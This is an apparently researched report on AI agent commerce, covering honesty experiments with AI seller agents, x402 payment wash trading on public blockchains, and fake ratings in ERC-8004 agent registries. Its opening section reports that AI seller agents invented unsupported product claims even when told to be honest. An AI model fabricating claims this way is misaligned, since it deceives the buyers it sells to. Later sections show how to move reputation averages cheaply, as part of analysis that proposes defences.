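In one experiment, AI sellers received partial descriptions of real products and were asked to write listings that would compete with those of rivals. Even when the sellers were told to be honest, between 63% and 80% of the claims they added had no support in the full product record, depending on the model and the type of competitive pressure. AI buyers offered little protection against these claims. When they chose between an honest listing and a copy with one invented feature, they preferred the copy at least 80% of the time.

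The penalty lowers a seller's reputation, which then reduces its sales:

*penalty* = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the share of buyers who complain, and *τ* is a threshold that allows for mistaken complaints. A seller whose share of complaints is below the threshold loses no reputation. The seller's current reputation is *r*, from 0 to 1. The overall strength of the penalty is set by *c*, and *λ* makes it harsher for sellers with good reputations. The researchers assumed that misled buyers complain less often about sellers they trust. With their value of 3.6 for *λ*, the penalty for the same complaints is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for a seller with a rating of zero.

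Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong, uniform penalty with no threshold. But the penalty alone barely changed what the AI sellers wrote. They became more honest only when, after a seller's reputation fell, the researchers also added a note to its prompt telling it to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them.

The most effective version kept the note in the prompt for the rest of the run. Together with the penalty, this version cut the fabrication rate by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. The comparison group received a neutral note and no penalty.

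A platform that runs agents for its sellers could add such a note. On an open network, the seller's operator writes the prompt, and an operator who profits from lying has no reason to include the note. The penalty could still drive away some of that seller's customers if buyers' agents pay attention to reputation. Yang and colleagues did not measure how well the penalty would protect buyers without the note, because every seller in their comparison of penalties received it.

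The penalty also depends on misled buyers noticing the problem and complaining. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the threshold is 7.5%. If *d* is the share of misled buyers who complain, a seller can mislead this share of its buyers without a penalty:

*f* = (0.075 − 0.05) / (*d* − 0.05)

If 30% of misled buyers complain, the seller can mislead 10% of its buyers. If only 10% complain, it can mislead half of its buyers, and if 7.5% complain, it can mislead all of them. The lithium seller might well stay below the threshold, since few of its buyers check the figures. Real reputation systems also have to deal with fake reviewers, and the experiment did not test sellers who work together.

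### Losses that users do not notice

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in the company's Slack workspace. Each agent had $100 to spend and made deals without asking its user for approval. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

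People nevertheless rated the deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. These findings support the concern that differences between agents could create inequality, but the participants were all colleagues and the market was not especially adversarial.

A complaint system would miss these losses. To find them, someone would have to compare prices for similar goods across many deals and know which model each person used. A platform that supplies the agents would have that information, but a public ledger would not.

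In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that buyers' agents can make poor choices even when nobody cheats. Their simulation, mostly by researchers at Microsoft, had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers wanted to avoid a closed platform, so they let any agent find and contact any other, but registration, searches, messages and payments went through one central server.

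GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible results for customers when given the three businesses that best matched a request, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Customers' total gains also fell when the number of search results rose from three to 100. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

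The agents also tended to accept the first offer, which gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold greater advantage from replying quickly than from making a better offer. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. If newer models do not, a seller of false reports could win customers by replying first, whether or not a company controls entry to the market. A search service that returned a short list of good sellers could help buyers in either kind of market.

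### What a direct comparison would need

*SYLVA* (2026), a design for an agent market, argues that open markets should do better than closed, all-in-one AI apps in three areas. The first is negotiation between organisations that cannot share their data, such as a hospital and an insurer. The second is work that depends on live private information or physical equipment. The third is regulated work, such as tax calculations, that providers guarantee with a deposit. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it does not compare open markets with marketplaces that a company controls.

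Researchers could use BazaarBench's published software and saved markets as a starting point for a direct test, running two copies of the same market with the same agents. In one, a platform would check sellers' identities and ban those it caught cheating. In the other, anyone could sell, banned sellers could return under new names, and buyers would rely on ratings and deposits.

The researchers would need to count the honest sellers that the platform rejected as well as the bad sales it prevented, because otherwise a platform could get a perfect score by admitting nobody.

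## What public payment records reveal about agents and their operators

In a real open market, outsiders have to work out from the payments which agents have cheated. Researchers could tell in their market experiments because they had set up the market. Most of the evidence from real markets comes from x402 payments on public blockchains, because Visa and Mastercard publish no comparable records for agents.

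The most detailed study is a census that Ling and colleagues released in July 2026. They recorded 136,708,672 x402 settlements (completed payments recorded on the blockchain) on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. About 85% of these payments went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group, so they are poor evidence that agents were buying from independent sellers.

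### How the counting rule changes the total

Because the ledger does not label x402 payments, the census counts only the signed USDC transfers that 30 known facilitators submitted. Other rules give very different totals for the same 280 days on Base:

| What to count | Value |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer sent by an address that ever submitted a signed authorisation | $42.3 billion |
| Every transfer made with a signed authorisation | $772.1 million |
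| Only those that a known facilitator submitted | $44.1 million |
| Only those that also reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue | $13.3 million |
| Only those whose payer also had no visible link to the service | $187,861 |

The first two totals include large transfers unrelated to x402, made by traders and company treasuries. To calculate the last total, the researchers had to decide which wallets belonged together.

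### Following the money

In wash trading, someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. To detect it, investigators often look for accounts that trade at regular intervals, repeat the same amounts or received their first money from the same source. Ling and colleagues point out that honest agents show all of these patterns too. An agent that pays $0.001 for each call to a data service makes thousands of identical payments, day and night. A company that runs wallets for its customers' agents may well fund them all from one account.

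Looking for throwaway wallets doesn't work either. Across the whole network, 73% of payers were active on only one day, compared with about 2% of payers in the fictitious and internal tiers described below.

The census therefore relies mainly on where the money ends up. A facilitator sends each payment to the seller and never returns it to whoever funded the buyer. If the money goes back to that funder, someone who controls the seller's wallet chose to send it.

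To trace these loops, the researchers grouped wallets that had the same funder, or whose addresses ended in the same unlikely string of characters, which suggests that one person generated them as a batch. A shared funder counted only if nearly all the wallets it funded belonged to one operation. Without this restriction, the customers of a cryptocurrency exchange would all have ended up in one group. The researchers then sorted every payment into one of three tiers:

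| Tier | What the records show | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The payment reached someone with no visible link to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Three wallets made more than 90% of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of one another. Four other groups circulated another $779,000 entirely among their own members.

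### The lnpay wallets

The largest internal group belongs to lnpay, which advertises a payment gateway. The researchers took the name from Coinbase's catalogue, where lnpay lists its receiving wallet under its own web address. The money moved as follows:

1. A funding wallet put in $10,000 of USDC.
2. It sent $40 or $50 at a time to 337 other wallets.
3. Those wallets made 31,551,433 payments to a single receiving wallet, the hub, and none to outside sellers.
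4. The hub took in $415,765 and sent $408,848, or 98.34%, back to the funding wallet.

The average payment to the hub was about 1.3 cents. If the original $10,000 was the only money involved, it circulated about 42 times. The 337 wallets also paid one another. Of the $1.26 million they received through x402, only $314 came from outside the group.

The remaining $6,917 did not return to the funding wallet, so Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal. They called a group's payments fictitious only if the group kept every cent.

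One explanation is that lnpay was inflating its payment count. Another is that it holds wallets for its customers' agents and uses the blockchain for its own bookkeeping, in which case real customers could be buying real services and paying lnpay another way, such as by card. The ledger records are consistent with both explanations, and the researchers make no claim about lnpay's intentions. Under either explanation, the 31.6 million payments are not purchases from independent sellers, just as entries in Stripe's internal accounts are not sales by shops.

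Other large groups had similar patterns. An operator called t54 accounted for 29.5 million payments, of which less than 1% left the group. 70% of its payers made their first payment on the same day. In a group called ainalyst, the hub funded a payer and got the money back 16 seconds later.

Shared funding can have an innocent explanation, so the researchers tested how much their result depended on it. The three largest internal groups each showed at least one other sign, such as money returning to the funder. When the researchers removed every group that might have been classified as internal because of shared funding alone, the fictitious and internal tiers still made up 72% of payments, down from 85%.

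### Why independent trade can only be bounded

The census gives a maximum for genuine trade by subtracting the fictitious payments from the total:

$44,121,384 − $23,862,638 = $20,258,746

This maximum includes $7.4 million of internal payments, in case real customers were behind them. Without those payments, it would be $12.8 million.

The lower bound on genuine trade is the $187,861 that services in Coinbase's catalogue received from payers with no visible link to them. The rest of the unattributed money went to wallets that the researchers could not match to any service in the catalogue. Some of these wallets may belong to private services that never joined it, and others may belong to ordinary people. Genuine trade could therefore be as high as $20.3 million, 108 times the lower bound.

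Even the lower figure could be too high, because a seller that bought from itself through separately funded wallets would appear to have independent customers.

Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range using payers' behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers as independent, operator-generated or ambiguous, and the researchers trained models on the clear cases. The models classed 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like operator-generated ones. But the labels were based on behaviour that honest agents share with wash traders, so the researchers left this result out of their range.

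The time of day gave a somewhat better clue. Payers of services in the catalogue were usually much more active at some hours, while payers in the fictitious tier worked at a nearly constant rate. In a random pair with one payer from each group, the catalogue payer would have the stronger daily rhythm about 85% of the time. The rhythm probably comes from people using the agents during their waking hours, so a fully autonomous agent that worked through the night for an honest customer would look more like a fake one.

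### Why someone would pay themselves

Public indexes rank x402 services by how many payments they complete, and some cryptocurrency projects promote their tokens by citing x402 activity. An operator can therefore benefit from a high count, which costs it very little to produce because it gets its money back and the facilitator pays the network fee. The fees for lnpay's payments came to between $33,000 and $82,000, depending on which of the census's two fee estimates is more accurate.

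Coinbase started charging a fee for each payment on 1 January 2026, and the census recorded its largest lasting fall in activity at the same time. You would expect this if free payments had encouraged inflated counts. But several large groups of wallets were also shutting down that month, so the fee may not have been the main cause.

The earlier boom came from fewer wallets making more payments. Between October and December 2025, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920.

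There was also much less to buy than the catalogue suggested. Its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 receiving wallets, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Two sellers had posted over three-quarters of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 52% replied with a request for payment.

### A second study of the same market

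Jin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in their study of the "Web4" economy, their name for an internet in which agents trade on blockchains. They counted 11,641,544 x402 payments on Base over 30 days, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. The payments totalled $639,049, an average of about 5.5 cents each. They described this as an active market based on repeated exchanges of small services.

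Jin and colleagues collected their data on 3 August 2026, about six weeks after the census ended, but the two studies differ more importantly in what they checked. Jin and colleagues confirmed that a known facilitator had handled each payment, and that the payer, recipient and amount in the instruction matched the transfer. These checks show that a payment took place, but not whether the same person controlled both wallets, so all of lnpay's 31.6 million payments could have passed them.

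Later evidence suggests that Jin and colleagues' averages are misleading. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, starting in mid-July. At that rate, it would have made about 4.8 million payments by 3 August. If Jin and colleagues' list of facilitators covered the wallet, those would be about two-fifths of the payments they counted but, at roughly 0.7 cents each, only about 5% of the value. Without this wallet, the average number of payments per buyer would fall from 689 to about 400.

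Of the 80,642 sellers on Base that Bitquery counted in July, 98% received fewer than ten payments, and few of those received any in August. About 1,300 sellers received at least ten payments in July, and roughly three-quarters of them were still trading a month later. Some repeated exchange of services does seem to occur, as Jin and colleagues thought, but among far fewer sellers than their total suggests.

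Nobody has published results from the census's ownership test for July and August. The wallet with 13.2 million payments could belong to an honest customer that uses one service heavily, or to the seller itself.

### Newer counts

Several companies have published their own figures, which cover different networks and exclude different payments. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* summarises a Visa-funded study with data from the analytics firm Artemis. Hodge's *Who’s Actually Paying?* (2026) uses data from the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs.

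| Source | Period and networks | Payments | Value | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026, several networks | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Payments that Artemis identified as wash trades or tests |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three networks | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Payments not handled by a known facilitator |
| Bitquery | August 2026, five networks | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | Failed payments and duplicate records |

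Bitquery reported such a high value because it counted every transfer with a signed authorisation, whether or not a known x402 facilitator submitted it. One service that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the money. Repeated payments within two small sets of wallets made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery classed as agent payments. The remaining payments, about 2.2 million a month, were among thousands of other buyers and sellers.

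Old figures also circulate as if they were new. In Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z compares three totals for the same 30 days in early 2026. The protocol's website, x402.org, showed $24 million, Allium's blockchain data showed about $3 million, and Artemis's filter reduced this to $1.6 million. In August, Solana Compass's *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions* still gave x402.org's 30-day total as $24.24 million, from 75.41 million payments. The website had probably not updated its figures, which would also explain why iProUP's total for July was so much higher than Allium's.

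Artemis also flagged an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the crypto research firm Four Pillars (2026). In another report, Four Pillars says the share fell from around 90% in the early days to between 20% and 30%. The market may therefore have become healthier after the large campaigns of late 2025, although Bitquery's findings suggest that a few wallets dominated the transaction count again by the summer.

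Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret so that operators can't design their payments to avoid it, but this also prevents other researchers from checking its results. The census's rules are public, so an operator could now fund each of its wallets through an exchange, where the census stops tracing funds, and its payments might then count as unattributed.

### Whether an AI made the payment

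Even a payment to an independent seller may come from an ordinary program that buys the same data every hour. Hodge tried to estimate how much of x402 commerce involves AI agents. Hodge excluded self-payments, sellers with fewer than ten buyers, and large flows from one or two payers, then applied two tests to the remaining $25.6 million.

The looser of two tests counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required the payer to continue this pattern for months, and either to buy from several sellers or to appear in an ERC-8004 registry. Payers that passed the looser test accounted for 7.5% of the money, or roughly $1.9 million, and those that passed the stricter test accounted for 0.6%, or roughly $150,000.

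Both tests assume that an agent shops around and therefore pays different prices. But as Ling and colleagues noted, an agent that relies on one data service may pay the same price every time. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would misclassify such an agent as a simple script, so the real share could be higher.

Chainalysis is more optimistic about its own data, finding that the field is "rapidly maturing" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). Part of the evidence is that the share of wallets receiving a second round of funding within 30 days rose from 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025 to 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* adds that the median time between funding a wallet and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes.

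Chainalysis concludes that people create wallets for particular tasks and keep using them. That may be true of many wallets, but an operator that funds its own wallets and immediately makes them pay one another would produce the same figures. The funding data would be more convincing if Chainalysis also reported how much of the money came back to the funders.

### What an overseer could learn from the ledger

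Ling and colleagues found the loops without asking Coinbase, lnpay or a court for access. A journalist, competitor or cautious buyer could do the same. If a card network's customers were paying themselves to look popular, outsiders would have to rely on the network to notice and report it.

The trading firm could use this method before buying its $4 lithium report. Even if the ledger shows ten thousand earlier payments to the seller, the seller could have made them all by moving a few hundred dollars between its own wallets. The firm's agent could check who funded the earlier buyers and whether the seller had sent money back to them. If it had, the agent should ignore those sales. Even if it hadn't, the firm still wouldn't know whether the report was any good, because the ledger doesn't record what the buyers received or whether they were satisfied.

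Failed payments are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues, who tested the security of x402 facilitators, found more than a million failed attempts on Base to use an authorisation that had already been used or cancelled. All of them came from 57 senders. The senders may have been trying to get several deliveries for one payment, or legitimate software may have retried after a delay.

The ledger can show which companies might be able to identify a wallet's owner. The three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times received their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate, which may know which customers made the withdrawals.

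An operator may also use several networks. Adrian (2026) reports in *x402-Zahlungen* that t54's dashboard showed nearly 12 million x402 payments on another blockchain, the XRP Ledger, by 3 October 2026. An executive at the company RippleX said most of them were for data and AI output. Because of t54's record on Base, there is good reason to check whether these payments are internal too, although that record doesn't show that they are.

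Banks' usual alerts would not work well on payments like these. Hodge explains that the payments are too small to trigger alerts for large amounts and so frequent that they would constantly trigger those for unusual numbers of payments. An overseer would do better to set alerts for money that returns to its source, although it would still have to investigate whether a company was just moving its customers' money around.

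### One facilitator in the middle

Anyone can run an x402 facilitator, but Coinbase's facilitator submitted 63.54% of the payments in the census. PayAI came second with 17% and Daydreams third with 9%. On Solana, where the count was rougher, Dexter handled 68%. Wang and colleagues also found Coinbase far ahead of its competitors in 2025, although both studies relied partly on the same public list of facilitators.

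This concentration is hard to see from the addresses alone. The 30 facilitators submitted payments from 129 addresses, and no single address had a large share. But nine of the addresses each handled between 3.24% and 3.26% of the payments. Independent competitors are unlikely to have such similar shares, so one operator was probably dividing its traffic evenly among those nine addresses.

Coinbase can also learn things that the public can't. In the message format that Wang and colleagues describe, a seller who asks a facilitator to check a payment includes the item's web address. Coinbase could therefore know that a payment was for a lithium report, while an outsider would see only $4 moving between two wallets. Coinbase could look for sellers whose customers all shared a funder and refuse to submit their payments, although those sellers could switch to another facilitator.

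By late summer 2026, the concentration on Base was even greater, but it was less clear who was behind it. Bitquery found that 20 wallets were submitting nine out of ten payments on behalf of 74,942 sellers. A single wallet had funded all 20 in the same instalments, so they almost certainly belonged to one system. Bitquery could not identify its owner, and the address publicly labelled as Coinbase's facilitator had submitted nothing in that period. A regulator could probably identify the owner by asking some sellers, because a seller's server has to contact the facilitator to get paid.

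## What public identity and reputation records reveal about agents

Payment records identify buyers and sellers only by their wallets. The ERC-8004 registries, which hold agents' public identities and other parties' ratings of them, could add a description of each seller and its customers' opinions of it. Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in both registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Few agents listed any service, and most ratings came from wallets that may have been coordinated.

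### Mostly empty registrations

An owner can register an identity without linking it to a file that describes the agent, and many never add one.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

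The paper's abstract calls the listed services "live", but the researchers counted any service declared in the file, so the share of working agents may be even lower. ASPERN, a data service that tracks agent-run finance, contacted 2,579 agent hosts and 683 answered, though its sample may differ from the paper's.

BNB Smart Chain has few empty registrations, but that is weak evidence of how many agents work there. Nearly 50,000 agents, almost all of them on that network, share the same one-line description of a trading agent.

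Owners can also create identities in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions produced 15,607 identities, almost half the total. Identities created together may have different operators. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's score must meet before a buyer can rely on it:

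1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few dishonest ratings cannot move the score far.
3. Each rating reflects a real interaction with the agent.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

The average of an agent's ratings met none of them.

The scales differ because reviewers can attach any label and almost any number to a rating. On Base, 730 entries with values above 100 recorded revenue. If an agent had one rating of 95 out of 100 and one revenue entry of $1,600, averaging them would give a score of 847.5. Even entries with the same label can use different scales. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the label "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100, so a 4 could be a very good mark or a very bad one.

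The standard stores ratings but deliberately leaves scoring to other services, and it includes a warning against averaging everyone's ratings. A service could produce a better score by selecting its reviewers carefully. But the standard relies on separate systems to establish which reviewers are credible, and Xiong and colleagues found that these did not yet exist.

### How one rating moves an average

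Suppose the lithium seller has 20 ratings that average 30 out of 100, and it wants an average of 90. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating *v* will move the average to any target *t* when:

*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

For the lithium seller, this gives a rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 30 = 1,290. The registry would accept it because it allows values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. A rival could use the same method against an honest seller. If that seller had 20 ratings averaging 95, one rating of −1,900 would reduce its average to zero. Even the most-rated agent in the study, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, could fall to zero after one rating of about −155,000.

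Capping ratings at 100 would help, but not much. The number of perfect ratings, *k*, that the lithium seller would then need is:

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) = 20 × (90 − 30) / (100 − 90) = 120

Posting a rating costs only the network fee. The median fee was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum, so 120 ratings on Base would cost about 32 cents. Most agents have few ratings and would need far fewer than 120 fake ones to reach a high average. With ratings capped at 100, one more perfect rating could bring the median agent on each network to an average of 90.

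Xiong and colleagues suggest using a median or a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. A median protects well against a single extreme rating. But 21 fake perfect ratings would outnumber the lithium seller's 20 honest ones and raise its median to 100 for less than 6 cents. A median therefore needs to be combined with a measure that makes it expensive to submit many fake ratings.

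To estimate what a manipulator could gain, the researchers looked at x402 payments on Base that they could match to a single agent. The median agent that received such payments earned $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a fake rating. This comparison shows that faking a rating is cheap, but not that it is profitable, because one better rating would not bring in an agent's entire past revenue again. The researchers did not measure whether manipulated scores caused anyone to lose money.

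### Ratings with no sign of a purchase

Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on each network had no link to a payment or a completed task.

The researchers also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever bought anything. Only 6.2% of the reviewers' wallets had sent a USDC payment of the type x402 uses. This makes most of the ratings doubtful but doesn't prove they are fake, because a real customer may have paid from another wallet. In the standard's discussion thread, for example, a developer describes companies whose agents pay through a regulated custodian, so the payment comes from the custodian's key.

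On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a description file, so a customer could not have learned from the registry what these agents did or how to reach them. This makes their ratings harder to explain innocently.

### Reviewers with a common funder

An agent's owner can get around the ban on self-ratings by rating the agent from extra wallets. This is Sybil behaviour, in which one party poses as many parties.

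Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing who first sent each reviewer the network's own currency, which a new wallet needs to pay fees. They then followed the chain of funders back. If wallet A funded B, and B funded C, both B and C belonged to A's group. They also joined groups across networks when the same address had funded reviewers on each. They flagged reviewers who shared a funder in this way, then recalculated agents' scores without them.

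| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some groups behaved much like a single operator. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and almost three-quarters of those ratings were 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. The flagging method excludes funders that are smart contracts, so it would normally miss the Base group and may undercount groups funded this way.

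The method may also flag honest reviewers. In their payment census, Ling and colleagues had to avoid grouping together all the customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. Xiong and colleagues describe no similar safeguard, and tracing funders back through several wallets makes this mistake more likely. They call the groups "candidate" campaigns, as does *AgentValve* (2026), a later design for controlling agents' payments that cites their results.

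Few ratings include a payment reference. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of those that do, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a reviewer's own claim to have paid is worthless as evidence. But they also traced 669 of these references to actual payments, all but one of which went to the escrow of Virtuals Protocol's job market for agents. The published results don't show whether coordinated reviewers were hiring their own agents or the method flagged real customers who shared a funder.

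Among agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged ratings were not always favorable. Some groups of wallets may be automated rating services rather than sellers praising themselves, but a buyer who mistook 20 wallets from one group for 20 independent customers would still be misled.

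Self-promotion seems more likely on Ethereum. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that listed a service there. Removing those reviewers' ratings lowered the median score by almost 16 points among agents that also had other ratings.

### How proof of payment would change the cost

If the registry limited ratings to a range of 0 to 100 and accepted them only from wallets that had paid the agent, the effect would depend on who was cheating.

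The lithium seller could still buy its own $4 report 120 times to raise its average from 30 to 90. Each payment would return to the seller, so it could reuse the same $4. It would pay about 44 cents in total, including the 32 cents in network fees and at most 12 cents to Coinbase's facilitator.

Requiring proof of payment would make it much more expensive for a rival to damage an honest seller's rating. If the seller had 20 ratings averaging 95, the rival would need 18 ratings of zero to bring the average down to 50. Without the requirement, those 18 ratings would cost about 5 cents. With it, the rival would also have to buy 18 of the seller's reports for $72, which the seller would keep.

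Proof of payment therefore protects much better against sabotage than against self-praise. To make self-praise expensive, an independent party would have to keep part of each payment. With a 10% commission, the lithium seller's 120 purchases would cost it $48. The Virtuals Protocol escrow already deducts fees before paying the agent. Another approach is to ignore ratings from buyers whose money returned to their funder, as Ling and colleagues did when they looked for genuine trade.

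The registry would also need a reliable way to match payments to agents. Several agents can share a payment wallet, and the Virtuals Protocol escrow pays addresses that differ from the agents' registered wallets. Xiong and colleagues could not match most payments to an agent, so they checked only whether a reviewer had ever paid anyone.

### Proposed changes and the response

Besides the median and proof of payment, Xiong and colleagues recommend that the next version of the standard should:

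- define a test for whether an identity is active, and hide inactive ones from searches
- give each label a fixed unit and range, and create one label for overall ratings
- limit how much each reviewer can affect a score
- make influential ratings more expensive, for example by requiring a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose
- limit the combined influence of wallets with the same funder, and stop wallets that share a funder with an agent's owner from rating that agent

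Careful operators could avoid the funder rule by using several exchanges, and the rule could penalise honest reviewers who use the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues suggest verified identities as an alternative, but someone would have to check those identities.

*AgentValve* instead has agents decide how much to trust one another. An operator who creates a thousand identities that vouch for each other does not increase honest agents' trust in the group. A likely drawback is that honest newcomers would also get little trust at first.

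Some projects already have similar protections, but these help only the buyers who use them. Helixa calculates its own scores for agents on Base instead of using the raw average, and Nuwa, a modified version of the registries, limits ratings to between 0 and 100.

Xiong and colleagues reported their main findings to the standard's proposers on the Ethereum team and revised the paper after receiving feedback. The paper does not include that feedback or indicate whether the proposers will adopt its recommendations.

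In *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide for the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, Singh (2026) argues that the standard was meant to put information about agents in a shared public format, not to guarantee that ratings couldn't be faked. Singh advises buyers to count only ratings that come from clients they know or include proof of payment. Ratings from known clients are safer, because the lithium seller could produce proof of payment by buying from itself.

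### The missing validation registry

The official validation registry, meant for independent checks of agents' work, was still missing from the main networks in September 2026.

Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry in April as available only on test networks. A working group was still finishing the rules for hardware attestation, in which a secure chip proves what code it ran. 0G Labs (2026) added its network to the official list in June with only the identity and reputation registries. Singh reported on 9 September that the developers had withdrawn the validation registry for rework.

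Versions of the validation registry exist outside the official set. The documentation for peaq, another blockchain, lists one on its main network. In the standard's discussion thread, AgentChain's developers describe connecting their own checking system to the registry's design on a test network. In their system, a worker leaves a deposit, anyone can dispute the result within about a day, and the side that is wrong loses its money. This works for calculations that someone can repeat, but it would not catch invented prices.

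### Later counts that disagree

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 networks on 3 August 2026. Xiong and colleagues had counted identities on three networks in May, and the August counts were lower for two of them.

| | Xiong and colleagues, 13 May | Jin and colleagues, 3 August |
|---|---|---|
| Identities on Ethereum | 32,343 | 29,172 |
| Identities on BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 238,206 |
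| Identities on Base | 50,985 | 40,591 |
| Ratings on Ethereum | 3,058 | 3,209 |
| Ratings on BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 11,705 |
| Ratings on Base | 122,798 | 418,959 |

The lower figures probably come from a difference in method. Xiong and colleagues counted every registration recorded on the blockchains, a total that cannot fall. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public website's data feed, which may leave out some entries or have failed to load them. They don't explain the difference. The number of ratings on BNB Smart Chain also fell, even though the registry keeps withdrawn ratings.

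Jin and colleagues treat ratings as a sign that people are using the reputation system, and by that measure Base is far ahead, with about ten ratings per identity. But they did not check who funded the reviewers. Since the earlier study flagged more than nine in ten ratings on Base, the rapid growth there could come mostly from ratings that study would also have flagged.

Some of the identities showed signs of activity. About 5% listed a service that uses MCP, the standard for connecting AI models to tools. In samples of the linked wallets, 85% on Base and 91% on BNB Smart Chain had sent at least one transaction in 2026, compared with 40% on Celo. However, a person or an ordinary program, rather than an AI agent, may have sent those transactions.

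By late October, ASPERN was reporting 941,317 registrations, 22% of which had a readable description. Registrations are growing fast, but they remain a poor measure of how many agents are active.

### What a registered identity gives an investigator

Suppose the seller of the false lithium report has an ERC-8004 identity. Even without the seller's real name, an investigator can see when the identity was created, which wallets have owned it and how its description has changed. The identity can also connect the seller to its income, because an owner who registers a new payment wallet has to prove control of it with a signature. The description may include a web address, which could lead to a hosting company.

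If someone has sold the identity, the investigator should look for the wallet that owned it when the firm bought the report. The ledger normally shows this, but an owner could instead hand over the wallet's secret key, and the identity would change hands without a transfer on the ledger.

An empty identity record adds little to the payment record. It still includes the owner's wallet, and an investigator who traces that wallet's funding might find an exchange that has verified its customer's identity, but the investigator could often do the same from the payment alone.

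Identities created in bulk can be more useful. If the seller's identity came from a batch of 50, the other 49 may belong to the same operator and be selling the same report. Or they may belong to unrelated customers of a platform like Nookplot, which might know which customer received the seller's identity.

The seller may also have identities on other networks, which it has no reason to disclose. Only 629 of the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied declared registrations on more than one main network. For 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two networks were not significantly correlated, so a good score on one network is weak evidence of a good record elsewhere.

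An investigator who starts with a payment will usually find no identity for the payer. ASPERN could match only 1,080 of 572,437 paying addresses, or about 0.19%, to a named agent.

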